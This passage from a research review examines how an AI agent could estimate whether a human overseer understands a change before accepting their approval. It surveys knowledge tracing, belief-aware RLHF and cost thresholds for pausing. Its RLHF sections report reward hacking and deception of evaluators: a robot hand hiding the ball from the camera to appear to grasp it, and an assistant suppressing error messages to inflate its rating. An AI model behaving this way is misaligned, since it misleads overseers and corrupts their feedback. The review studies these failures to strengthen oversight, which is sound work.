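Both methods need a series of marked answers, but overseers mostly write comments and requests. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tutors built on language models, describes the same problem in tutoring, where the evidence of what a student knows has to be found in free text. If our developer writes, "Fine, but run it after the backup," her comment shows that she has thought about losing data, but not whether she knows about the lock.

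Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, use a language model to read such evidence. They give it the maths problem and the conversation so far, and ask for one word describing the student's ability. The difference between the model's scores for "GOOD" and "BAD" is *θ*. They get *d* the same way, from the scores for "HARD" and "EASY" as descriptions of the tutor's next question. They then put both numbers into the item response formula and train the model on whether students answered that question correctly.

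On conversations between tutors and students on the maths platform Eedi, the method reached an AUROC of 0.65. The best of five older models, which used only topic labels and whether past answers were right, reached 0.56, so the text of the conversations adds useful information. Modelling difficulty separately added very little, since an earlier language-model method without it scored almost the same. The new method reached 0.77 on a second dataset, in which GPT-3.5 simulated the students. Real people's mistakes may well be less regular, so 0.65 is the better guide to how well the method would work on overseers.

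A system could also describe a person's knowledge in words. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) uses one language model to summarise what a student seems to know and a second to predict the student's answers from that summary alone. In the results below, GPT-5 wrote the summaries. It also made the predictions for simulated students, while a smaller model trained for the task made them for real students.

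| Students | Accuracy of always predicting "correct" | Best older model | Predictions from summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 623 on Eedi | 68% | 72% | 70% |
| 996 in XES3G5M, a Chinese dataset, in translation | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Simulated | 55% | 90% | 87% |

For real students, none of these methods beats simply predicting that every answer will be correct by more than a few points, and on XES3G5M the summaries do worse. But that baseline never identifies a misunderstanding. Predictions from the summaries reached an AUROC of 0.73 on Eedi and 0.76 on XES3G5M, so they can help an agent decide which topics to ask about.

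Accuracy can be misleading. Berthon and van der Schaar gave the language model Gemma 3 27B the XES3G5M students' full histories without further training. Its AUROC was 0.78, so it ranked answers fairly well, but only 33% of its predictions were right because it predicted far too many mistakes for students who were right 85% of the time. Adjusting its predictions using known answers from a few students could correct much of this error.

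Describing what a student knew was harder than predicting the student's answers. When GPT-4o received a true description of what each simulated student knew, it predicted 98% of answers correctly. But in an example where three models had to write the description from 50 answers, one model found one of the student's four misconceptions and the other two found none.

One advantage of a written summary is that people can correct it. If the agent wrongly writes that our developer thinks forbidding empty values is instant, she or a colleague can correct the summary. In a test on simulated students, the researchers removed all questions on one topic from the record. Adding one sentence to the summary about the student's grasp of that topic raised accuracy from 75% to 79%.

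### Exposure is not understanding

Some systems treat telling a person something as evidence that they understand it. In *Ask Good Questions for Large Language Models* (Wu and Lu, 2025), a system identifies the concepts in each of its replies and adds a simulated correct answer for each one to the user's record. Under this rule, an agent that mentioned the lock in its summary would raise its estimate of the developer's understanding of the lock, even if she never read that sentence.

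*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) instead has an agent ask questions that reveal how deep someone's knowledge goes, such as how a concept differs from a similar one. It also recommends asking about a concept's limits, because competent users can apply the concept accurately but experts also know when it breaks down. For example, the agent could ask our developer when a database can forbid empty values without scanning the whole table.

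*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses more careful rules for what people learn from an explanation. Its simulated user has a map of a topic's concepts, with each concept linked to the ones it depends on. The user may be unaware of a concept, struggle with it, partly understand it or know it well. Explaining a concept well moves the user up one level, but just mentioning it can only move them from unaware to struggling. The user can't get far with a concept until they understand the ones it depends on, and too many unfamiliar concepts at once slow them down. If our developer doesn't know that a database holds a lock until the whole migration finishes, then under these rules she won't fully understand why the checkout freezes, however well the agent explains it.

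To test the simulator, the researchers collected 705 conversations in which people at three levels of knowledge used AI assistants to work on competition maths or questions from professional fields. They compared pairs of assistants, or pairs of teaching styles, and checked whether the simulator ranked each pair in the same order as people's ratings and test scores. After they excluded pairs with almost no difference in the human results, the simulator matched those results in 73% of comparisons for maths and 74% for the other questions, where chance would give 50%. It did best for novices, matching all 13 of their maths comparisons, but was no better than chance for people with intermediate knowledge of maths.

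KnowSim's detailed knowledge map may add little. On the one measure that all the simulators could produce, KnowSim agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons (77%). The best of the simpler simulators, which used a fixed profile of the user, agreed in 16 (73%).

These results are also about groups, while an agent needs to predict what one person will understand. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to estimate what an individual knows at the start of an open conversation. Their rules could help the agent update an estimate after explaining something, but the agent would first need a good estimate.

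### Estimating whether one person is right about one case

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, came closer to what an agent needs. They estimated how likely a particular person was to be right about a particular case and compared that with how likely the AI was to be right. The task was again to predict from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The method has four steps:

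1. The person makes 20 predictions without AI.
2. Software fits a decision tree to these predictions and turns it into if-then rules. The person can then edit the rules to match how they actually decide.
3. For each new case, the system finds the ten most similar cases with known answers and applies the person's rules to them.
4. The system estimates the person's chance of being right from how many of the ten the rules get right. Less similar cases count for less.

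Each of the ten cases has a weight *w* = 2 / (2 + distance), where the distance measures how much the case differs from the new one. A case contributes *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 0.5 if the rules get it right and (1 − *w*) × 0.5 if they get it wrong, and the estimate is the average of the ten contributions. Suppose the rules get eight of the ten right and all ten are at a distance of 1, so *w* is 2/3. The estimate is then 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.70. If the ten cases were very different from the new one, the estimate would be close to 0.5, which is appropriate because they would provide almost no evidence about how the person would do.

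The researchers first tested the method on 30 people. The edited rules predicted 80.7% of their decisions on 20 new cases, compared with 77.5% for the unedited rules, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Since unassisted people were right about 70% of the time, always predicting the right answer would have matched roughly 70% of their decisions.

The method's average estimate for each person correlated with that person's actual accuracy at 0.48. The estimates partly identified who was good at the task, but this correlation doesn't show whether they predicted which cases each person would get wrong. The more relevant test used only cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Choosing whichever had the higher estimate was correct in 76% of these cases, compared with 67% for a rule that trusted the AI only when its confidence was above 70%.

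A second experiment, with 289 people in the final analysis, tested whether the estimates improved decisions. The AI was right in 70% of cases.

| What people saw | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's recommendation and confidence | 72.0% |
| The recommendation and both estimates | 75.8% |
| The recommendation only after deciding for themselves, if their estimate was higher | 76.7% |
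| An explanation without the recommendation, if their estimate was higher | 75.4% |

The estimates helped people get nearly one more case in 20 right. Only the group that sometimes decided first did significantly better than the group that saw the AI's confidence. People who benefited mostly did so by following fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations.

The estimates may not explain all of the benefit. Making people decide first, or hiding the recommendation, could reduce reliance on the AI even if the system chose the cases at random, and no group tested random selection. Showing people the estimates directly avoids this problem, but a quarter of those who saw them said they ignored them. One objected that the AI "did not actually know about me", a reasonable doubt after 20 predictions.

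The system's estimate could also be used to check people's stated confidence. A year later, Ma, Shi and colleagues trained people to judge their own confidence better on the same task.

The 2023 method would be hard to use for migrations. The income dataset has almost 49,000 cases with known answers, and five facts are enough to measure how similar two cases are. Two migrations can differ by a single keyword, such as CASCADE, and have very different consequences. A system that measured similarity by text would treat them as nearly the same case.

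### What a language model may already represent about its user

A language model that adapts its explanations to the reader may already represent something about what the reader knows. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the model's internal activity. They might record that activity while the model talks with experts and novices, then test whether a probe can distinguish the two groups. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses the related problem of extracting a model's representation of its user.

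Even an accurate probe may be detecting vocabulary rather than understanding, because experts and novices write differently. It might class our developer as an expert because she writes fluently about databases, even though she has never heard of the tax report. A better test for oversight would be whether the probe outperforms job titles at predicting which questions about a new migration developers will get wrong.

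An AI's confidence isn't always a good guide to its own mistakes, so it may be a poor guide to where people will struggle. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability with every label, on 18 labelling tasks. When judging empathy in messages between people supporting each other, Jev was at least 90% confident about 78% of items. It was right on only 38% of those, about the same as its 37% accuracy on all items.

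The researchers expected Jev to be unusually poorly calibrated on another task, recognising features of Indian English, but it was the best calibrated of the 22 models in the main comparison. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking each new task against a small set of known answers before trusting a model's confidence.

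Even perfect calibration wouldn't solve the problem, because confidence in a label isn't a prediction of what people will think. The agent may be 99% sure, and right, that its migration locks the table while our developer has no idea that it does. Researchers need individual people's answers to test predictions of what people will think, and only one of the 18 tasks came with individual annotators' scores.

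### From school exercises to oversight

Tutoring software usually has the right answers and can give students many questions about the same skill. An overseer may see a particular migration only once, and her approval doesn't reveal whether she understood it.

Berthon and van der Schaar's datasets suggest that predictions improve when a student answers more questions on each topic. Each simulated student answered about 52 questions per topic, and the best methods predicted their answers far better than the simplest guess did. The Eedi students each answered at least 40 questions, but these were spread over so many topics that each topic had fewer than two, and the advantage shrank to a few points. Some of the difference must come from the simulated students' more regular behaviour. Still, our developer is closer to the Eedi students, and she won't answer 40 questions in one sitting.

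Some parts of her work do repeat. She might review table-locking changes every week, and a trial run can supply the right answer each time. The agent could keep an estimate for each recurring topic, such as locks, indexes and recovery plans, and update it as in Bayesian knowledge tracing. After a few months the estimates might be fairly reliable, as long as the agent allowed for forgetting and didn't assume she had learned everything it told her.

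That wouldn't work for facts that matter only once, such as which report reads the delivery region. For those, the agent could check who wrote the report, who last changed it and who discussed it. In a study by Oertel and colleagues, programmers found more faults in their own code than in unfamiliar code, so authorship is a reasonable starting point for an estimate, though people forget old code and may never have understood code that an agent wrote for them.

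The agent also has to combine its estimates, because the developer may need to understand several things at once. Suppose she must be able to answer six questions before approving the migration, and she has a 90% chance of knowing each answer. If these chances are independent, she has only a 53% chance of knowing all six. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who knows about locks is more likely to know about indexes. Averaging the six estimates would give 90%, which is too optimistic.

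A model of what our developer knows also doesn't show whether she is paying attention. If she has a 90% chance of understanding a migration when she reads it carefully, but reads only half of them carefully, her chance of understanding the next one may be as low as 45%. The agent would also need evidence of her attention, such as the log of which lines appeared on her screen.

Tutoring research offers less evidence on whether such estimates improve what a system does next. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of AI tutors. In 20 of them, the tutor estimated what the learner knew, and in 14 it used that estimate to choose its next step. Only nine studies combined both steps with an explicit teaching strategy and a measured result, such as whether students learned more or completed their task.

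For now, a rough model of the developer's knowledge may be most useful for choosing what to ask her. In the simplest item response model, a question reveals most about a person when the predicted chance of a correct answer is near 50%. If the agent is 95% sure she knows about the lock but can't tell whether she knows what else uses the old column, it should ask her about the column.

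## How could training use a model of what the overseer believes?

Estimating what our developer knows can help the agent decide what to ask her. Estimating annotators' beliefs could also be useful in training, where their ratings shape how a system behaves. An annotator may praise something that never happened, and a model of her beliefs could show what she thought had happened. The theory is fairly well developed, but nobody appears to have tested it on real people's ratings.

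### Rating what seems to have happened

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgements instead of a goal that a programmer has written down. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a cycle of three steps:

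1. A person (the evaluator) watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal.
2. Software fits a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, to these choices.
3. The system practises to raise its score and produces new clips to compare.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

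To fit the reward function, the software usually assumes that people tend to pick the more valuable clip, and do so more reliably when the difference is large:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(value of A − value of B)))

The number *β* determines how consistently evaluators pick the better clip. If *β* is 1 and clip A is worth two points more than clip B, they pick A about 88% of the time. The formula uses the value of what happened in each clip, but evaluators can only judge what they believe happened.

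In one of OpenAI's tasks, a robot hand had to grasp a ball. It instead learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Evaluators rated the clips as if the hand had grasped the ball, and training reinforced the wrong behaviour. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

That worked because the researchers knew what the evaluators had missed and could make it visible. Evaluators can't always correct their own mistakes by checking more carefully. In the main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

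*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a system can learn, every robustly capable system will end up giving the answers the evaluator would consider right, even where they are false. Correcting the ratings therefore requires information about the evaluator's mistakes that the ratings don't provide.

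### An evaluator who sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the system sees everything and the evaluator sees only part of it. In one example, an assistant is supposed to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only the log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

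The researchers replaced the value of what happened in the RLHF formula with the value the evaluator expects, given what she believes. Suppose she values a skipped installation at 0 and a failed one at −5. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, she values that log at

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5

By hiding the error, the assistant has raised the rating of a failed installation from −5 to −0.5.

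An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, so the evaluator suspects the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to produce long logs she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They proved that if the same events always produce the same log, and standard RLHF leads to behaviour that isn't really the best, at least one of the two problems must occur.

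They then tested a version of RLHF that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF failed in all four test cases, while the belief-aware version found the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case fitted more than one set of values. In the case that failed, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices couldn't show how much she minded the suppression.

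Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in a model of the overseer's beliefs cause only small errors in the values inferred from feedback, as long as the feedback would determine those values if the belief model were exact. When the feedback wouldn't determine them, some values that fit it perfectly can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

The simulated evaluator assigned a probability to every possible sequence of events, which no real person does. Our developer, for example, doesn't form beliefs about every row of the orders table. Lang and colleagues therefore suggested modelling only the features of a situation that people care about.

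### Crediting the event the evaluator believed in

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, developed that suggestion into a theory. They start with a trajectory, the full record of what a system did, and describe it by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. A second description gives the features the evaluator believes are present. Each feature has a weight, which is how much the evaluator cares about it. In the simplest case,

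true value = sum of (weight × how far the feature is present)

feedback = sum of (weight × how far the evaluator believes it is present)

The weights are the same in both lines because they represent what the evaluator wants, and she is mistaken only about what happened. Software can therefore find the weights from her feedback and the features she believed were present, then apply them to the features that were actually present.

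Suppose an evaluator values a grasp at 10 points, and the hand in front of the ball makes her 90% sure that she is seeing one:

| Clip | Ball grasped | Evaluator's belief in a grasp | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand grasps the ball | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The hand is in front of the ball | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |
| The hand is beside the ball | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Standard RLHF assigns 9 points to putting the hand in front of the ball. With the belief model, the software divides 9 by 0.9 and finds that a grasp is worth 10 points. The second clip contains no grasp, so its true value is 10 × 0 = 0. Her praise still counts, but as evidence that she likes grasping. (Real comparisons reveal only differences between clips, so the zero in the last row is a choice of scale.)

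### When the feedback leaves values open

Now suppose the hand sometimes crushes the ball, and the camera doesn't always show it. There are two features, grasped and crushed:

| Clip | What happened | What the evaluator believes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grasped | Grasped | 10 |
| B | Grasped and crushed, out of view | Grasped | 10 |
| C | Neither | Neither | 0 |

The feedback shows that a grasp is worth 10 points, but it gives no information about the value of crushing, because the evaluator never believed that any crushing had happened. Her feedback would be the same whether crushing was worth −30 or +30 points. So the true value of clip B is unknown, even with a perfect model of her beliefs. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined.

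One more clip can remove the ambiguity. If the hand grasps and crushes a ball in full view and the evaluator gives the clip −20, crushing must be worth −30. Clip B is then also worth −20, although she gave it 10. A belief model is complete if the feedback determines the value of everything that can happen, even if it doesn't determine every weight. For example, if the hand were too weak to crush a ball, the feedback wouldn't need to determine how much the evaluator minds crushing.

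A wrong belief model can make the software misjudge what the evaluator wants. If the software assumed that she had noticed the crushed ball in clip B, it would infer from her 10 points that she doesn't mind crushed balls. Lang and Forré also discuss an evaluator who misses a vulnerability in code, where the same mistake would make her seem indifferent to security.

In practice, nobody knows exactly which features an evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore need only a belief model that covers hers, meaning that its features can be combined to reproduce hers, both as they really occurred and as she believes they did. For example, an evaluator may think only about damage, while the model tracks crushing and scratching separately. The model covers hers if adding crushing and scratching gives the right amount of damage, both as it really occurred and as she believes it did. If the model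 is also complete, the software will infer the right value for every trajectory.

A model with more features can more easily cover the evaluator's beliefs, but each extra feature adds a weight that her feedback has to determine. To find separate weights for crushing and scratching, for example, she may have to rate clips in which she believes only one of them happened. A model with very many features could cover almost anyone's beliefs and still have many weights that the feedback doesn't determine.

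### Could a foundation model supply the beliefs?

Writing down the features by hand is feasible for a robot and a ball, but not for software with thousands of lines. Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Roughly, the proposal works like this:

1. A foundation model processes the whole trajectory. Its internal activity serves as the description of what happened.
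2. Developers adapt the model to mimic the evaluator. The adapted model's activity describes what she believes happened.
3. Software finds weights that predict her feedback from the second description.
4. It applies those weights to the first description.

For this to work, both versions of the model must represent a feature in the same way, or the weights won't carry over. The first version must also detect what really happened. If it fails to detect that a tax report reads the delivery region, it can't correct the rating of an evaluator who doesn't know this. The adapted version has to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes, which is harder than just having less information.

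No one appears to have published an experiment with this method. Lang and Forré call for experiments and, in the journal version of their paper, describe the proposal as preliminary.

The closest evidence comes from Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*. They tested whether Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, could predict people's answers in nine earlier studies of understanding code. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 1.63 and the original Llama 1.85, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 20% and 16%. Centaur also depended less on seeing the same person's earlier answers.

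Three of the studies used "atoms of confusion", small code patterns that mislead readers. Centaur beat Llama in one of them, did about equally well in another and was slightly worse in the third. These studies matter most for a belief model, which is needed where people's beliefs differ from the truth. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that Centaur's training data may not cover the thought processes that such patterns trigger, and that more training on them might help.

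A belief model may also need to include what the overseer believes about the agent's capabilities, as well as what she believes happened. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found, in a study with human participants, that changing people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Our developer might approve a risky plan from an agent she considers skilled and reject the same plan from one she doesn't.

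### Training an estimator directly

To know whether our developer understands a migration, an agent doesn't have to reconstruct everything she believes. AI developers could train a comprehension estimator on past reviews in which someone tested the overseer's understanding. Nobody appears to have built the estimator described here, but researchers have tested its parts separately.

The inputs would be whatever the agent can observe before the developer decides:

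- **The material she saw.** In five of Lehmen and colleagues' nine studies, predictions became dramatically worse without the code. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood their programs better when the agent had written simpler code, so readability is probably a useful input too.
- **Her questions and checks.** A developer who asks how long the table will be locked has at least thought about the lock.
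- **Timing,** measured against her own usual pace.
- **Her past answers,** summarised for each topic by knowledge tracing.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared several possible inputs to a model of what the overseer believes. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that the automatic checks didn't catch. People found and fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Heart rate and breathing didn't separate successes from failures, and the differences in eye movements weren't consistent when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures.

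Time looked more useful. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. When they dealt with the error, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 42.5%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But fixing an error takes time, so some of the extra minutes may have come after they understood the problem. An estimator should use only the time before they understood it. People's ratings of their own thoroughness also helped when the researchers compared each person with themselves. The sixteen people who dealt with one error and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught.

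The content of people's checks may be the best input. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. People did an extra check in 65 of the 71 cases. In only 35 did a check produce evidence of the planted error, and in five of those they misread it. An estimator that only counted checks would have missed most of these differences. The researchers had to classify people's messages and tests by hand to judge whether a check was relevant, and two of them agreed on 75% of a sample. A language model might be able to do this during a review, but the researchers didn't test that, and they don't claim to offer reliable detection in real time.

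### What the estimator should learn from

The estimator also needs a label for each past review showing whether the person understood. The label could come from testing the person's prediction with a trial run, from checking whether they caught a planted error, or from an explanation in their own words. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares developers' explanations of their solutions with the code they submitted, and separately assesses their accounts of how they worked. A developer can accurately describe how she worked with the agent and still be wrong about what the code does.

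An overseer's approval would be a bad training label for whether they understood what they approved. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read a privacy policy and took a comprehension test. When the test didn't affect whether they could agree, 96.9% of those who passed agreed to the policy, as did 97.3% of those who failed. An estimator trained on those agreements would learn nothing about who understood the policy.

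Objections are only slightly better evidence of what an overseer understands. *TellOnce* (2026) tested simulated users on 790 moments from five AI researchers' work with coding agents. The researchers had corrected the agent in 357 of these, and in those cases the simulation identified the preference behind the correction about 67% of the time. That is useful for predicting when someone will object, but people who stay silent may have understood and agreed, or may have missed the problem.

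If the agent collects labels by testing the developer only when it already suspects a misunderstanding, the estimator will never learn from cases where it was wrongly confident that she understood. The agent should also test her on a few reviews chosen at random. It should record the estimator's inputs before each test, because a question about the lock may make her think of it.

Labels would be scarce, because two tests a week would give about 100 a year for one developer, spread over many topics. A practical estimator would probably start from many developers' reviews and adjust to each person as her answers came in.

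### Rewarding honest probabilities

Training also needs a loss, a number that says how bad each estimate was. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the estimator gives its true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the person understood and 0 if not:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

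Suppose the estimator gives an 80% chance that our developer knows what the migration does to the checkout. The agent asks her whether customers can place orders while the migration runs. She says yes, but a trial run shows that they can't. The estimate's score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. An estimate of 30% would have scored 0.09. If she had answered correctly, the 80% estimate would have scored only 0.04.

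To see why squaring matters, suppose developers in her situation understand 60% of the time. An estimator that says 60% has an expected Brier score of

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Exaggerating the estimate to 90% worsens the expected score, raising it to 0.33. Without the squares, the expected loss would be 0.48 for an estimate of 60% and 0.40 for an estimate of 100%, so training would push the estimator to output 100%, meaning that the overseer certainly understands. The logarithmic score that Lehmen and colleagues used is also proper, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

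### Systems that do part of the job

No published system appears to estimate whether an overseer understands and then use that estimate to decide whether to accept an approval. Some systems do adapt their explanations to the person. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) rewrites explanations of an AI's plans to suit the reader's level of understanding, but in its construction example, people could tell only about half the time what kind of reader an explanation was for. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) corrects people in conversation when they draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, then tests them without its help.

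Other proposals control decisions by testing people's understanding directly instead of estimating it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human auditors question an AI development team about its own work, without letting the team use AI to answer. The auditors can hold up the work if nobody responsible for it understands all its key aspects. One version of the privacy experiment also used a test, and people who failed it couldn't agree to the policy. Both tests take up people's time in every case they cover. *I don't know anything about laptops!*, a study of shopping assistants, lists real-time assessment of users' knowledge as future work.

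### Correcting a rating or questioning an approval

Training can use a belief model to reinterpret feedback after someone has given it. If an annotator praised a migration because she thought it kept the delivery region, training could reward keeping the region instead of deleting it. This helps later versions of the agent, but it can't bring back a column that our developer has already agreed to delete. To prevent that deletion, the agent has to act before it accepts her approval, which is when a comprehension estimator would be useful.

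Reinterpreting feedback also takes more knowledge, because it depends on both what the annotator believed and what really happened, whereas a comprehension estimator only has to give the chance that she understood. But training can draw on thousands of ratings, so random errors in the belief model partly cancel out, although errors that all annotators share do not. Judging a single approval doesn't allow this averaging.

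An annotator usually never finds out that the software has reinterpreted her rating, so she can't object if the reinterpretation is wrong. But before a developer's approval takes effect, the agent can tell her that the migration will stop customers from ordering and ask whether she still wants to run it. Her answer would be better evidence of what she wants than any reconstruction. It could also serve as training data, since her reaction to a lock she knows about shows how much she minds one, just as the evaluator's reaction to the ball crushed in full view showed how much the evaluator minded that.

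## When should a low estimate cause a pause, a deferral or an escalation?

Suppose the agent estimates a 55% chance that our developer understands the migration she is about to approve. Whether it should act on this depends on how much harm a mistake would cause, how much an interruption would help, and how good the estimate is.

### Finding the threshold from costs

Say there is a 1% chance that the migration contains a fault that would cost the shop $10,000, for example by freezing the checkout at noon. If nobody catches the fault, the expected cost is 1% of $10,000, or $100. A developer who understands the migration catches the fault 90% of the time, which leaves an expected cost of $10. One who doesn't understand it catches the fault 14% of the time, roughly the rate at which the testers in Anthropic's study refused dangerous commands, which leaves $86. If *p* is the probability that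 she understands, the expected cost of accepting her approval is

10*p* + 86(1 − *p*) = 86 − 76*p*

The agent could instead pause and explain the migration. Suppose the pause costs $20 in time and delay, and developers then catch the fault 80% of the time. The expected cost is $20 for the pause plus $20 for the faults they still miss, or $40. Pausing is cheaper when

86 − 76*p* > 40, which means *p* < 46/76 ≈ 0.61

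At 55%, the agent should pause.

This calculation assumes that everyone catches 80% of faults after the explanation, even a developer who would have caught 90% without it. Her rate could drop like this if she read the explanation instead of the commands. If she still catches 90%, the threshold rises to about 0.70.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the fault would cost $1,000, pausing is never worthwhile, because the pause costs more than the harm it could prevent. If the fault would cost $100,000, the threshold is 0.84. Using one fixed cut-off for every decision would therefore be a mistake. The agent also has to estimate the harm, and an agent that doesn't know about the tax report will underestimate that harm and pause too rarely.

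Typical rules for when an agent should escalate depend on the stakes but not on whether the overseer understands the request. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating when the chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit.

How much a pause disrupts work depends on what else the developer has to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy person. Their measure of disruption counts the interruption, the time she spends answering and the delay to each task separately. An agent with other work can benefit from asking early, because it can carry on while she answers. Which question she should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so no agent can work out the best order from its own task alone. On simulated tasks, a policy that considers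 how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced disruption by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. But Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always correct, which a low comprehension estimate would give reason to doubt.

### What a weak estimator does to the rule

Suppose 20% of developers don't understand the migrations they approve, and the agent sets its cut-off so that it wrongly flags 20% of those who do. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, the AUROC determines what share of the misunderstandings it catches:

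share caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 0.84)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and 0.84 is the point that 20% of the curve exceeds. With the costs above, the results for 1,000 migrations are:

| Estimator | Misunderstandings caught | Flags that are right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the agent never pauses | 0% | – | $25,200 |
| AUROC 0.55 | 25% | 24% | $27,700 |
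| AUROC 0.90 | 83% | 51% | $22,300 |
| Perfect, with no false flags | 100% | 100% | $16,000 |

The weak estimator, which is about as good as the small gaze model tested on new readers, is worse than no estimator. It raises 211 flags, 51 of them correct. After a flag, the chance that the developer understands is still 76%, above the 61% threshold, so pausing does more harm than good on average. With an AUROC of 0.90, a flag lowers that chance to 49%, and pausing does more good than harm on average.

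Under this flagging rule, an estimator needs an AUROC of about 0.74 to break even. People's own confidence reached only 0.62 in the experiment with logic problems. Berthon and van der Schaar's predictions of real students' answers reached 0.73 and 0.76, which would be just below and just above the break-even point if they worked as well on developers.

The cut-off also affects the cost. With an AUROC of 0.90, a cut-off that flags only 8% of the developers who understand would catch 65% of the misunderstandings and reduce the cost to about $21,100. With an AUROC of 0.55, practically no score would be extreme enough to justify a pause.

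An agent with a weak estimator should therefore base its decision mainly on the stakes. If the fault would cost $100,000, the threshold is 84%, which is higher than the 80% chance that an average developer understands, so the agent should pause for every developer, even if it has no estimator.

The bell curves may understate how reliable some signals are, such as a log showing that the deletion command never appeared on the developer's screen. An agent could act on those few clear cases and ignore the remaining scores.

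### False alarms and the wording of alerts

People who receive many unnecessary warnings tend to stop paying attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. If our developer starts skipping the agent's explanations, a pause no longer raises her chance of catching a fault to 80%. When she doesn't understand the migration, the expected cost is then $106 with the pause and $86 without it.

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model this by treating engagement as the chance that a person follows the AI's advice. In their main simulation, each piece of unnecessary advice reduces engagement by 30%, so three in a row reduce it from 100% to 34%. Engagement recovers when advice prevents a mistake, or when the person makes a mistake without it. As the simulated person moved between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, 91% of decisions were correct when the system timed its advice to preserve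 engagement, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that the advice is always right, and Steyvers and Mayer haven't tested them on people. Staying silent helped only when the person almost never needed advice on familiar tasks. When the simulated person got 20% of familiar tasks wrong, constant advice worked as well as the best-timed advice.

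An agent can also shorten its warnings by leaving out what the person already knows. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch four simulated drones for problems, helped by a voice assistant. A briefing before each scene covered some of the coming problems. One version of the assistant announced problems in full, in order, until it ran out of speaking time. The other shortened its alerts about problems from the briefing and used the time saved for the rest.

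People with the second assistant caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% with the first. The difference was larger when the briefing had covered only a few of the problems (86.0% against 74.5%). For our developer, the agent could leave the column deletion she asked for out of its message and start with the tax report.

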